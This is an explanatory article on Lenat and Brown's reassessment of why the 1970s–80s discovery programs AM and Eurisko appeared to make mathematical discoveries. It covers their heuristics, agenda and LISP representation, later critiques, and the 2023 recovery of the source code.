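# "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work": Lenat and Brown's 1984 Reassessment of Two Discovery Programs

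## What AM and Eurisko were and what they were said to discover

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and John Seely Brown asked why two programs that Lenat had written seemed able to make discoveries. The first, AM (1976), started from a small stock of ideas about sets and went on to define numbers, multiplication and primes, though Lenat had not programmed it to look for them. He built its successor, Eurisko, to find new rules of discovery as well as new concepts. Ken Haase of MIT recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Haase also thought it unusual that Lenat went back to explain what had gone wrong, since AI researchers mostly left a project alone once it had been famous.

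Lenat and Brown treated AM's success as a fact and wanted to know where it came from. They probably used "appear" in the title because of a question they raise in the abstract, "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs find. When AM printed a definition that a mathematician would recognize as the primes, some of the credit might belong to its search method, some to LISP, the programming language Lenat wrote it in, and some to the person reading the printout.

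The paper exists in two versions. The short one is on pages 236 to 240 of the proceedings of the 1983 AAAI conference, a yearly meeting of AI researchers. The long one is on pages 269 to 294 of the August 1984 issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, directly after Ritchie and Hanna's *AM* (1984), a critique of Lenat's program. Catalogues sometimes confuse the two versions. The Interlisp project's catalogue lists an abstract beginning "Seven years ago" under the journal paper, while the index Paper Digest lists the same abstract under the conference paper. Seven years from 1976 is 1983, so the abstract fits the conference paper better.

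### How AM worked

Lenat's 1976 Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, began with the idea that a finished discovery can be traced back to simpler concepts. Suppose a researcher knows this rule: if a function maps members of A to members of B, and B is ordered, look at the members of A that map to the extremes of B. If the function maps each number to its set of divisors, and those sets are ordered by size, the primes are at the small end. To explain how someone thought of primes, one then has to explain only how someone thought of divisors. A second rule, to look at the inverse of any interesting function, traces divisors back to multiplication, and similar steps lead back to concepts as simple as equality and the union of two sets. These if-then rules of thumb are called heuristics. The AM program applied them in the opposite direction, starting from the simple concepts and working up.

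AM started with 115 concepts by the thesis's count, which Lenat rounded to a hundred in the abstract and in a later summary, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*. They covered sets, lists, equality, substitution and a few dozen operations on them. AM began with nothing about numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 labelled fields, called slots (facets in the thesis), most of them blank at the start. In the thesis's sample record for primes, the Examples slot holds 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, other slots hold three equivalent definitions and some conjectures, and the Worth slot, AM's rating of how valuable the concept was, holds 800.

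At each step, AM chose a slot of some concept and worked on it, guided by about 250 heuristics, though critics later disputed that count. Some heuristics filled slots. For example, AM could find examples of primes by looking through the known examples of numbers, since primes are a kind of number. Other heuristics created concepts. If a few examples of X were also examples of Y, AM could define a concept for things that are both. Others proposed further work, such as generalizing X if examples of it turned out to be very rare. AM found hardly any pairs of equal sets, so it loosened "equal" and got, among some useless variants, "has the same size as", which led to numbers.

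AM put proposed tasks on the agenda, a ranked list that included the reasons for doing each one. It took the top task, ran the heuristics stored with the relevant concept until the task's allowance of time and memory ran out, and then took the next. "This is the whole control structure!" Lenat wrote. Each reason had a rating between 0 and 1000. To rank a task, AM took the square root of the sum of the squared ratings and multiplied it by a weighted average of the Worths of the kind of act (weighted 0.2), the slot (0.3) and the concept (0.5). Reasons rated 200 and 100 combine to about 224 before the multiplication, and another reason rated 100 raises that only to about 245, so one strong reason counts for more than a couple of weak ones. Lenat found that the exact formula mattered little compared with whether the heuristics attached sensible reasons.

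Thousands of tasks were possible at any moment, and Lenat judged that typically about six of them were reasonable. He said AM seemed intelligent mostly because of how it chose among them. In one experiment, AM alternated between its top task and a task picked at random. This slowed it only by about half, but the person watching no longer found it at all credible as a rational researcher. The result makes it hard to judge the method by how the printout reads, since a run that seemed irrational could presumably have produced most of the same discoveries.

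### From multiplication to primes

AM represented a number as a bag, an unordered collection in which repeats count, so three was a bag of three identical tokens. Multiplying 2 by 3 meant replacing each token in a bag of two with a bag of three, then removing the inner brackets to leave six tokens. AM found this operation while trying ways to replace the members of one collection with another. It later reached the same operation in three other ways, including repeated addition. This agreement was surprising by AM's own measures and gave multiplication a high Worth.

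Because multiplication had a high Worth, AM worked on more tasks about it, including a search for its inverse. AM had found that neither order nor grouping affects a product, so it applied multiplication to a whole bag of numbers at once. The inverse then had to return every bag of numbers greater than 1 that has a given product. For 12, those bags are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM combined the bags for a number to reach the concept of its divisors, and soon had 26 examples, such as 1, 2, 3 and 6 for 6.

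Next came the rule about extremes. AM looked for numbers with very few divisors:

- With no divisors it found nothing, and conjectured that no such number exists.
- With one divisor it found only the number 1.
- With two it found 24 examples, such as 13, and no obvious pattern. It made them a new concept.
- With three it found 11 examples, such as 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. They were all perfect squares.

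To find what its numbers with three divisors had in common, AM picked one of them, 49, and looked up which other concepts it was an example of. It found "odd number" and "perfect square" and tested both on the other ten numbers. Only "perfect square" fit them all, so AM checked their square roots and found that each had exactly two divisors (169 has three, and its root 13 has two). Conversely, squaring a number with two divisors gave a number with three. AM estimated the odds of a coincidence at under one in a thousand and raised the interest rating of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The human at the terminal then renamed them from "Numbers-with-2-divisors" to "Primes".

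Once primes had become interesting, AM returned to the inverse of multiplication and checked which patterns in the bags of factors for 12 held for other numbers. One pattern was that every number had a bag containing only primes. AM created a separate concept for these all-prime bags and found that each number had exactly one, such as (2 2 2 2 3) for 48. The claim failed for 0 and 1, so AM restricted it to numbers above 1. The result was the unique factorization theorem: every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes.

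AM reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by the same steps with addition in place of multiplication. It printed that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". A single rule produced this apparent judgment of taste. When AM created a concept by looking at the extremes of an operation, the rule attached a note that conjectures tying the concept to that operation were likely to be useful. AM had derived primes from divisors, so the note applied to conjectures about primes and multiplication, not addition. Lenat remarked that AM unfortunately had few rules of this kind, which in effect wrote small new heuristics.

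### How much of it was AM's doing

The user could interrupt AM, ask it why it expected something, rename a concept or push it towards another topic. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), a revised chapter of the thesis, Lenat wrote that all the discoveries he reported came from "totally unguided runs", and that good guidance would have sped AM up by a factor of two or three. He may well be right that the user did not choose the direction of these runs, but the user did help with the computation. *Results* (1976), the chapter in which Lenat went through one good run task by task, shows the user supplying faster procedures for square roots, for the inverse of multiplication and for divisors, the operation on which the discovery of primes depends. AM had already defined all three and could compute them slowly, so the user made the concepts faster to explore but did not supply them. He also supplied the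 familiar names that make the trace so readable. Lenat had tidied the wording of the printed excerpt too, and warned that AM's apparent command of English was "a typical AI illusion".

AM did not prove its conjectures, and Lenat had not designed it to. They were patterns that held in the examples it had tried, and some were false. In the run Lenat listed, AM concluded that if a product is a perfect square, then so is each of the numbers multiplied. But 2 times 8 is 16, a perfect square, and neither 2 nor 8 is one. Lenat noted that the mistake did no harm.

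In the thesis abstract, Lenat credited AM with rediscovering "hundreds of common concepts". He gave a more careful count in *Evaluating AM*, where he wrote that AM produced about 200 new concepts. Some 130 were acceptable, in the sense that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen were significant. The other sixty or seventy were "real losers". One was an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third. AM also composed the operation "compose" with itself, and then composed the result with itself. It spent an average of 1.5 tasks on each failure and about twice that on each of the better concepts, so its ratings did sort good from bad to some extent. I would sum up AM's achievement as the two dozen significant concepts, which is still a lot for a program that began without numbers.

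Two ideas were new to Lenat. One was the class of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM found a regularity in how these numbers factor into primes, and Lenat developed a small theory about them. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same class in 1915. The other idea applied Goldbach's conjecture to angles. It states that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes in degrees are each 0, 1 or a prime number.

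### Where AM ran dry

A run ended when AM used up its memory, after a couple of hours of processor time and at around 300 concepts. But Lenat's *Evaluating AM* does not attribute the program's limits to memory. AM progressed from sets to numbers, and then to primes and divisibility, but got no further. It defined exponentiation, found nothing interesting about it and dropped it. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, without which it could not go far in number theory. When Lenat added some concepts from plane geometry, AM did well again for one step, generalizing the equality of figures into ideas such as similar triangles and parallel lines.

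Lenat first attributed AM's success to its heuristics, arguing that a few hundred good ones are enough to steer a search through elementary mathematics. He thought its performance declined because the heuristics stayed the same while the subject changed. A rule like "look at extreme cases" applies to primes as well as to sets, but it contains nothing learned from working with primes. Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight" because people learn which rules are useful in a field by working in it. AM opened new fields but had almost no way to learn new rules from working in them, so it did worse the further it moved from its starting concepts.

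This diagnosis fits the record, though the experiments in the thesis do not really test it. Lenat varied the Worth numbers, the agenda, the starting concepts and the heuristics, but he had no version of AM that could write good heuristics for number theory, so he could not see whether such a version would have kept going.

### Eurisko

The obvious remedy seemed to be to have the program explore heuristics as AM had explored sets and numbers. Lenat conceived AM's successor, Eurisko, in 1976, and after six years of work he described it in *EURISKO*, published in 1983. AM had kept its heuristics in the slots of mathematical concepts. In Eurisko each heuristic was itself a concept, with its conditions, actions and Worth spread over many slots, so the program could look for examples of it, rate it and make altered versions, as AM had done with "equal". The kinds of slot were also concepts, and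 so was the main loop, which picked a topic, then a task within the topic, then a heuristic for the task. Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would usefully rewrite that loop, but he reported that its attempts always ended in bugs.

Lenat listed eight task domains for Eurisko. Five were outside mathematics: the design of naval fleets (for a war game whose tournaments later made the program famous), biological evolution, games in general, LISP programming, and the design of three-dimensional computer chips. A sixth was sets and numbers, which AM had already explored. In the last two, Eurisko worked on parts of itself, looking for heuristics that help to find heuristics and for new kinds of slot. Lenat reported powerful new concepts, designs and heuristics from this work, but he admitted that learning heuristics by discovery had proved much harder than he first thought, and that the successes were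 recent. The operations that had so often turned one good mathematical concept into another almost always produced useless rules when he first applied them to heuristics.

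## Lenat and Brown's explanation: the fit between LISP and mathematics

Lenat had applied the same operations to heuristics as to mathematics, so the difference probably lay in the material. To explain it, Lenat and Brown reexamined what AM changed when it invented a concept. Each concept had a definition slot containing a predicate, a small LISP program that returned true if a given object was an example of the concept and false if it was not. AM would edit an existing predicate, treat the result as the definition of a new concept, and search for objects that passed the new test.

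On this view, AM was an automatic programmer. Lenat wrote in his 1983 paper on Eurisko that AM explored "small Lisp predicates", and it found mathematical concepts because so many of those predicates express them. He wrote that AM's success, seen this way, looked "much more like a fluke".

LISP makes such editing easy because a LISP program is itself a list, which another program can take apart and reassemble. AM made routine edits, such as chaining two functions together, substituting one function for another, or removing a recursion. For example, the test for a set of sets checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout this test to get a test for lists of lists, a sensible neighbouring concept.

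Another simple edit gives a two-input function the same input twice. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) listed the results for six operations. Two are useful concepts, since multiplication becomes squaring and addition becomes doubling. The other four are basic facts: the union or intersection of a set with itself is the same set, and subtraction and the logical operation "exclusive or" always give zero.

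### From equal lists to numbers

AM's step from sets to numbers is the best illustration. AM had a recursive test for whether two lists are equal, which means that the test compares the first elements and then calls itself on what remains. In simplified LISP:

```
(SAME x y) =
  (IF (OR (NULL x) (NULL y))
      (AND (NULL x) (NULL y))
      (AND (EQUAL (FIRST x) (FIRST y))
           (SAME (REST x) (REST y))))
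```

NULL is true of an empty list. If either list has run out, the answer is true only if both have. Otherwise the first elements must be equal and the rest of the two lists must pass the same test. Now delete the condition that compares the elements, and rename the function:

```
(SAME-LENGTH x y) =
  (IF (OR (NULL x) (NULL y))
      (AND (NULL x) (NULL y))
      (SAME-LENGTH (REST x) (REST y)))
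```

The new program removes one element from each list until a list is empty, and returns true if the other is empty too. Given (A B C) and (D E F), the original program returns false and the new one returns true. Removing one condition turned a test for equality into a test for having the same number of elements, though neither program contains the concept of number.

An operation called Canonize then produced the numbers. As Haase describes it, Canonize took two tests, one looser than the other, and looked for a function f such that x and y pass the looser test exactly when f(x) and f(y) pass the stricter one. For "same length" and "equal", f replaces every element with the token T. Both (A B C) and (D E F) become (T T T), and AM could use these collections of Ts as numbers.

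The first program has three parts that an edit could remove. Without the comparison of elements, it tests whether two lists have the same length. Without the recursive call, it tests whether they have the same first element, a dull but meaningful idea that AM also defined. Without the check for empty lists, it never stops when the two lists are equal. Two of the three deletions therefore give something meaningful, and the same-length test leads to arithmetic. The hit rate, meaning the share of edits that yield something meaningful and useful, is very high.

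Short definitions matter because the number of possible programs grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, there are 8,000 sequences of three symbols and about ten trillion sequences of ten. A search that uses little mathematical knowledge can find a three-symbol concept by chance, but will almost never find a particular concept ten symbols long. Lenat credited the brevity of mathematics in LISP to John McCarthy, who designed the language, and to the logician Alonzo Church, whose notation for functions McCarthy borrowed.

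Lenat also conceded that AM's starting concepts had made arithmetic easy to find, because they included the bag, the natural way to represent numbers. He concluded that AM's discovery of arithmetic, its best-known result, had "little significance".

The argument also led Lenat to a new explanation of why AM stopped making discoveries. As AM built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits that had worked on short programs seldom worked on long ones. In 1976 he had blamed a lack of new heuristics. He now thought he had overlooked the importance of the representation because it had worked well, since a shortage of heuristics looks like the main problem as long as the representation fits the subject.

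### Why heuristics were different

When Lenat first had the program work on heuristics, two slots, IF and THEN, held most of each heuristic's definition. Each slot contained a large piece of LISP, about 60 lines on average and often more than a page. AM's operations suited pieces of about two lines, and Lenat wrote that "time after time, the results were terrible." A page of code may test conditions, set up records, adjust ratings and print messages, and a single deletion will usually break something.

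Eurisko's later work on ordinary LISP programs revealed one reason. Some programs use AND to join two independent conditions, as in the test for equal lists, and an edit can drop either one. But programmers also use AND to mean "do this, then that". Suppose a program checks that x is a number AND that x is greater than 5. Without the first check, the second will cause an error when x is a word. After many such errors, Eurisko produced a heuristic that favours dropping conditions only where their order does not matter.

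A bad heuristic also does more harm than a bad concept that leads nowhere, because it can go on creating tasks and concepts for as long as the program relies on it. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times the effort of testing a concept, since the program may have to invent and examine a dozen concepts to do so. Even if the same proportion of its attempts had succeeded, Eurisko would therefore have learned heuristics much more slowly than AM learned mathematics.

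### Rewriting the heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to give heuristics a language that suited them as well as LISP suited elementary mathematics. One of his examples is a rule for generalizing a predicate that is hardly ever true, the kind of rule that took AM from "equal" to "same length". In the old style, it looks roughly like this:

```
IF    the program has just worked on a predicate P,
      and P is true under 5% as often as the average predicate,
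      and at least 10 seconds and 300 memory cells remain
THEN  propose the task of generalizing P,
      and cut the Worth of P by 10%,
      and cut the Worth of its specializations by 50%,
      and raise the Worth of its generalizations by 20%,
      and print an explanation
```

Each of these English phrases stands for several lines of LISP, all packed into two slots. In the new style, the same rule has many slots with a little in each:

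| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| If-just-finished-a-task-dealing-with | a predicate P |
| If-truly-relevant | P is true under 5% as often as the average predicate |
| If-resources-available | 10 seconds, 300 memory cells |
| Then-add-task-to-agenda | generalize P |
| Then-modify-slots | Worth of P −10%, of its specializations −50%, of its generalizations +20% |
| Then-print-to-user | the rule in English, with P's name filled in |
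| Worth | 600 |

Now a small edit makes a small change in what the rule does. If Eurisko changes 5% to 10%, the rule applies to predicates that are a little less rare. If it empties the resources slot, the rule runs even when memory is short. Eurisko also had a description of each kind of slot, including what its entries should look like and roughly how long they should take to run, so it could replace an entry with another of the same kind. It edited the entries themselves, then assembled them into LISP to run them.

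Some of these edits were still mistakes. One heuristic, H12, had succeeded so often that another rule led Eurisko to generalize it by changing AND to OR in its If-potentially-relevant slot, which holds a quick check to run before the slower one in If-truly-relevant. The altered rule passed the quick check much more often but the slow one no more often, so it only wasted time. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the error. One of those it kept was never to replace AND with OR in an If slot. Having separate slots for the two checks made it much easier for Eurisko to locate the mistake than one long IF would have.

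Lenat found the new slots by looking for code that many heuristics shared. Many heuristics printed a message near the end, so he made a ThenFinallyPrint slot and moved the printing there. By 1982 Eurisko used over a hundred kinds of slot and could propose new ones itself. When its chip designs began to have dozens or hundreds of entries under Parts, it split that slot into Gates, DopedRegions and other categories. On average it defined a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

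Brevity is a flawed goal by itself, because any rule becomes short if someone defines a word for it. Lenat's 1982 paper gives the example "Children CanBeTrainedLike Chickens", a three-term heuristic whose content is nearly all in the definition of CanBeTrainedLike. He thought a new term was worth defining if a program used one heuristic very often or if the term would shorten several. That test seems right, since a term that shortens only one rule just moves the long code into the term's definition.

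### What improved

Lenat reported that as the average slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, the old operations again produced "a high percentage of 'winners'", but he did not give the percentages. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Eurisko's work on LISP programming. Lenat had split some functions into slots and left others as blocks of code, and Eurisko succeeded only when it modified the functions with slots.

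One success involved two LISP tests, EQUAL, which checks whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, a faster test of whether they are the very same object. Eurisko found from examples that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL. It then put an EQ test at the front of EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this sped EQUAL up, and it exposed a small flaw in that version of LISP. Eurisko later swapped the two tests in its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most replacements of EQUAL with EQ introduced bugs.

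The results in mathematics are harder to interpret. Eurisko started with AM's concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's had done. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful kinds of slot. But none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, the kind Lenat had said AM lacked. He suggested that mathematicians had left little for a simple program to find there, or that he had organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Because Eurisko had both new slots and new heuristics, we cannot tell from its successes which of the two AM had needed more.

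People still did much of the engineering. Lenat wrote that the ties between the new language and heuristics came "partly by design and partly by evolution", and compared the design part to McCarthy's work on LISP. He had wanted to describe every function in Eurisko with its own record, so that the program could study and change all of them, but had done this for only about half. He improved some of the program's mathematical discoveries by hand, for example by replacing a slow factoring procedure with a fast one. During the work on fleet design, he went through the previous night's results each morning and removed heuristics that he thought were wrong.

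### The control code

Better slots did not help Eurisko rewrite its main control loop. Its attempts always introduced bugs, which Lenat attributed to its poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

Storing the loop as concepts did help in other respects. Eurisko could explain to a user what it was doing and why. It could detect when it was probably stuck in an endless loop, because it kept records of how long each function usually took. It could also detect badly built heuristics. A heuristic's If-potentially-relevant check should be quicker than its If-truly-relevant check, and Eurisko found and corrected many heuristics in which the first check was slower.

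The bugs limit the argument about representation, because the loop was already written in Eurisko's own language. Lenat described large programs as thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", where almost any random change causes an error. Smaller pieces make it easier to change one part sensibly, but a program that rewrites its main loop must also predict how the change will affect everything else, and a better format for the code is not enough for that.

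### Form and meaning

Lenat and Brown concluded from this that, in general, the syntax of a representation should mirror its semantics. Syntax is the form of an expression, and semantics is its meaning. When the two match, a small change in form usually produces a small, sensible change in meaning.

For example, the phrase "the size of ships is large" could mean that every ship is large, that a ship is large unless there is evidence otherwise, that there are many ships, or that the records about ships take up a lot of memory. Lenat gave each meaning its own place in Eurisko, so a heuristic that looks for patterns in memory use does not treat the size of a record as the size of a ship.

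Haase argued that AM's numbers, which were bags of Ts, were only tokens that represented numbers mainly to the user. AM had made one particular collection, (T T T), rather than the class of all collections with three members. Lenat supplied the connection to that class when he named the concept "Numbers". Haase also found that Canonize could recognize only a few simple kinds of grouping, so AM used it only once, to create these numbers.

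AM did, however, add, multiply and factor its bags of Ts and find patterns in the results, and it did not need the name "Numbers" to do so. It seems fair to credit the program with as much of the concept as it could use. But a reader who sees the word "Numbers" in AM's printout knows much more about numbers, such as their use in measurement, fractions and counting everyday things, and can easily credit the program with that knowledge too.

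Lenat and Brown found more of Lenat's own knowledge in AM's basic procedures. AM's heuristics relied on ideas such as "similar to" and "not often", which are very hard to define in general. Lenat had written short, crude LISP versions that were good enough for elementary mathematics, and he and Brown realized only while writing the paper how much mathematical knowledge those versions contained.

Critics had objected that much of the work was ad hoc, improvised by Lenat piece by piece. In the abstract of the journal paper, Lenat and Brown reply that this improvisation may be a source of power. This is reasonable engineering advice, because a crude test of similarity that suits the subject may be more useful than a general one that nobody can write. But the same test may be useless in another subject. Their defence also implies that Lenat deserves more of the credit for AM's discoveries, because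 he chose the shortcuts.

### The turn to Cyc

Lenat and Brown planned in 1983 for the program to take over more of this work. They discuss why it is so hard to supply large AI programs with knowledge in a passage from their conference paper, which the blog page *Doug Lenat* (2023) reproduces. Most researchers were working on better tools to help people enter it. Lenat and Brown thought finding a suitable representation was just as serious a problem, and they were trying to get Eurisko to extend its own vocabulary of slots as it entered new subjects.

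In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to encode common knowledge by hand. He had come to believe that programs like AM and Eurisko stopped producing new ideas because they contained so little knowledge outside their subject. There are signs of this view in his earlier papers. In 1982 he reported, with some surprise, that analogy was a better source of new heuristics than generalizing or specializing old ones, and a program can draw analogies only to things in its knowledge base. In 1983 he wrote that machines should look for discoveries in little-explored fields until they could match the breadth of human insight and analogy.

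The argument about LISP implies that each subject needs a well-chosen vocabulary. That alone does not lead to Cyc, which relied on the amount of knowledge. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough facts and rules, the system would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions after some 2,000 person-years of work, but it never learned by itself on the scale he had predicted.

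## What critics disputed and what later evidence shows

### Ritchie and Hanna's objections

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna accepted that AM's performance was impressive, but objected that readers could not tell from Lenat's published description which techniques had produced it. They argued that AI researchers often built large, impressive programs, AM among them, without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others little to build on. The Xerox researcher Daniel Bobrow (1981), in *Your Paper on Heuristics*, had already told Lenat that one of his drafts "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results". ARPA, a US defence agency, funded much of the AI research of the time.

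Lenat saw the critique almost two years before the journal printed it. He drafted a reply in October 1982 but did not publish it. In it, he strongly agreed with the critics' moral but wished they had chosen someone else's program. He then went through their questions one by one.

Critics asked how AM ran its Suggest rules, the heuristics that propose new tasks. Lenat answered that AM kept them all in one list and ran the whole list whenever the priority of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold. Critics also asked how a rule's condition could begin with "After trying to". Lenat explained that AM ran the relevant rules in order, then ran them all a second time, and kept a detailed record of the work on the task, so a rule could act on the failure of the others.

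Lenat maintained that he had reported the control structure correctly and that only some of the rules were complicated. That is hard to accept for the second pass through the rules and the special procedure for a weak agenda. Both are part of how a program controls its work, and neither is in his short summary of the loop.

The critics also asked how many rules AM had. The thesis lists some 240, but Lenat had often coded several rules that worked together as a single large piece of code. He wrote that AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big, if each piece of code counted as one. When rules share code, nobody can switch off just one of them to see what it contributed.

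In his most important answer, to a complaint about documentation, Lenat said that the obscure low-level code the thesis called "hacks" was central to how AM worked. AM had begun as a thesis on automatic programming, and he now said that a fundamental source of its power was writing tiny LISP programs and testing them on examples. The "hacks" were knowledge about how to write such programs in his dialect of LISP. He had therefore already outlined the explanation that he and Brown later published.

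In the journal paper, Lenat and Brown sorted the difficulties into four kinds. They considered omitted heuristics the most serious. The thesis did not explain how AM tested for "not very often" or "related to", because the code had seemed trivial to Lenat. Miscommunication was the most common, because Lenat had condensed large pieces of code into short English phrases and lost the exceptions. They attributed other complaints to misreading and admitted a few real inconsistencies, such as whether slots had subslots. AM kept running out of memory, so Lenat had repeatedly changed its format to save space while he was writing the thesis.

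Lenat and Brown also conceded that Lenat should have provided the code. I think the critics won this part of the argument. Most of the puzzles had answers, but readers needed Lenat to supply them, and one of the omissions contained much of AM's mathematical knowledge.

### What the thesis experiments tested

AM's discoveries could have come from its heuristics, from the fit between LISP and mathematics, or from people who steered the program and read too much into its output. Lenat's experiments in *Results* are relevant to all three explanations, although he ran them mostly to find out how finely he had tuned the program.

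| Change to AM | Result |
|---|---|
| Start all 115 concepts with a Worth of 200, instead of 100 to 600 | Much the same discoveries in the same order, each taking about three times as long |
| Hold every Worth at 200 throughout, including those of new concepts | About five times slower, with the delay growing over time |
| Pick at random from the top 20 tasks | About three times slower |
| Pick at random from the whole agenda, never drop a task, and start every Worth at 200 | At least a hundred times slower, with mostly useless new concepts |
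| Rank tasks by how many reasons they have, ignoring the ratings | AM never chose some kinds of task, such as checking examples |
| Remove the concept of equality | AM never found numbers |
| Add the Cartesian product, which pairs each member of one set with each member of another | AM first reached multiplication through it, and valued multiplication more highly |

AM's heuristics created concepts and tasks and also rated them. The first five experiments, which test the rating, suggest that it mattered a great deal but that the exact numbers did not. AM did poorly when tasks were not ranked at all. In the first experiment, it corrected most of the concepts' Worths itself, because investigating overrated concepts turned up little of interest, while underrated ones proved interesting once AM reached them. Picking from the top 20 tasks did limited harm because many of them were good and AM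 spent less time on tasks with low ratings.

Lenat did not test the other job experimentally. He decided against systematically removing heuristics until AM was more developed. He had added some to fix specific problems, which would return without them, and AM had never used others. He did describe a good test, which was to stop AM just before a major discovery, delete the heuristic it was about to use, and see whether it still made the discovery.

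The geometry experiment is the best evidence for the heuristics. Lenat added geometric concepts but no new heuristics, and AM still made progress, so the general heuristics worked on more than sets and numbers. But Lenat had also written the geometric definitions as LISP programs, so the result fits the argument about representation just as well.

Removing equality, the test that AM had loosened to reach numbers, had the most drastic effect of any change to its starting concepts. Even with all its heuristics, AM found neither equality nor numbers by another route, and it spent its time deriving boring facts about kinds of lists and sets. Lenat called AM "minimally competent", meaning that it looked much less intelligent if he removed any knowledge and slightly more intelligent if he added some. He suspected that AM would recover from the loss in a longer run.

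People's contribution is harder to measure. Even if nobody guided AM during its best run, Lenat chose to report that run because it was the best. He also noted that by guiding AM he could get a few discoveries it would not otherwise have made. He could steer it between runs as well. A run took an hour or two of processor time, but the whole project used about 500 hours, and Lenat spent about 600 hours of his own time modifying, debugging and experimenting. Because he knew elementary number theory, he could see when AM missed something, change a rule and start again. All programmers work like this, but the finished heuristics may therefore contain a good deal of knowledge about what AM was supposed to discover.

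### Dietterich's objection

In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), a message to a mailing list for AI researchers, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University complained that nobody yet knew why AM had worked. Lenat had by then given three explanations. In his thesis he credited AM's heuristics, and in his paper with Brown he credited its representation. In 1987 he and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that AM and Eurisko had ultimately lacked a massive store of common knowledge. Dietterich objected that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations, and he called AM a success in its behaviour but a failure in method.

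He was testing his own explanation, that AM's ways of creating concepts generated a space dense in interesting mathematics. If so, the heuristics were unimportant, because a program could try every combination with polynomially rather than exponentially more computation. LISP was unimportant too, because AM very rarely edited the inside of a definition. AM evidently had not needed common knowledge, since it had succeeded without it.

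The run in *Results* partly supports him on LISP. AM did read the code of a definition when it loosened equality into "same length". But it found squaring by giving multiplication the same number twice, factorization by inverting multiplication, and divisors by composing two operations. A program can do all this without reading the functions' code. Part of the disagreement is over words, since Lenat and Brown counted composition as a mutation. Their argument seems strongest for the step from equality to numbers and weaker for the later steps, which would probably have worked in any language that lets a program combine functions freely.

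Some experimental evidence also came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had devised a set of operators and applied them by brute force. Dietterich reported that the search found addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots and logarithms, among others, without changing the internal form of any starting concept. This is good evidence that a program can reach basic arithmetic without AM's heuristics. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AM's work, because the reported list contains neither primes nor conjectures. Someone also still has to pick the interesting results out of everything a brute-force search produces.

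### Haase and Cyrano

An argument Haase made in March 1987 shows how far brute force can go. With a fixed set of ways to combine concepts, one round of combination gives a manageable number of new ones. For example, if a program starts with ten concepts and one operation that combines any ordered pair, the first round gives 100 combinations. Feeding these back in with the original ten gives 12,100 in the next round and about 147 million in the one after that. A program can therefore try everything near its starting point, but must soon become selective. So Dietterich could be right about the early discoveries while Lenat was right that a longer search needs heuristics.

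But a program gains nothing by selecting concepts it cannot work with. Haase used the term closure for the requirement that a program be able to form new concepts from those it has already formed. AM's rule for creating an intersection met this requirement because AM could intersect the result with something else. AM used another rule, Canonize, only once, to produce numbers, and it failed the requirement because those numbers had no structure that it could group again. Haase thought such rules had contributed significantly to AM's eventual failure. This explanation differs from all three of Lenat's, since more heuristics, shorter definitions or a store of common knowledge would not have let AM apply Canonize again to the numbers it produced.

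Haase tried to remedy this in Cyrano, which he called a "thoughtful reimplementation" of Eurisko. He built a first version almost directly from Lenat's descriptions, then replaced its records with a language for defining types, or classes of objects. The second version expressed every new concept in this language, so it could combine new concepts in the same way as old ones. It represented five as the class of all lists with five elements, whereas AM had used one particular bag of five Ts. It also carried operations over to the new classes, so that joining two lists became adding two numbers.

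Haase hoped that Cyrano would group numbers into further classes, such as those of clock arithmetic, where 13 and 1 count as the same hour, but in 1987 it had not yet done so. He wrote that it had not advanced enough for him to learn from it how to discard unpromising concepts. His diagnosis of Canonize convincingly explains one dead end, but the unfinished program could not show that closure would have kept AM going. Haase continued the work in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (1990).

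His paper also gives some support to Ritchie and Hanna. In Haase's account, AM found primes by identifying factorizations that were pairs, and Goldbach's conjecture by restricting addition to primes. In the run Lenat listed, AM found primes by counting divisors, and reached the conjecture by examining ways to write even numbers as sums. AM may have taken different routes in different runs. But Haase was a careful reader who had partly rebuilt the program, and he still described its two best-known results differently from the thesis, so the documentation was probably not as clear as Lenat thought.

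### The recovered code

For decades nobody could settle such questions by examining the code. Lenat's thesis named AM's files on a Stanford computer and invited readers to "steal" them. He was more protective of Eurisko, and in later years he said he had kept no copy of either program.

In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for the file names in the thesis and found both programs in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive. White_Flame recounts the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. By early 2024 another programmer, seveno4, had run Eurisko "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern version of the Interlisp system that Lenat used, and had published instructions for running it.

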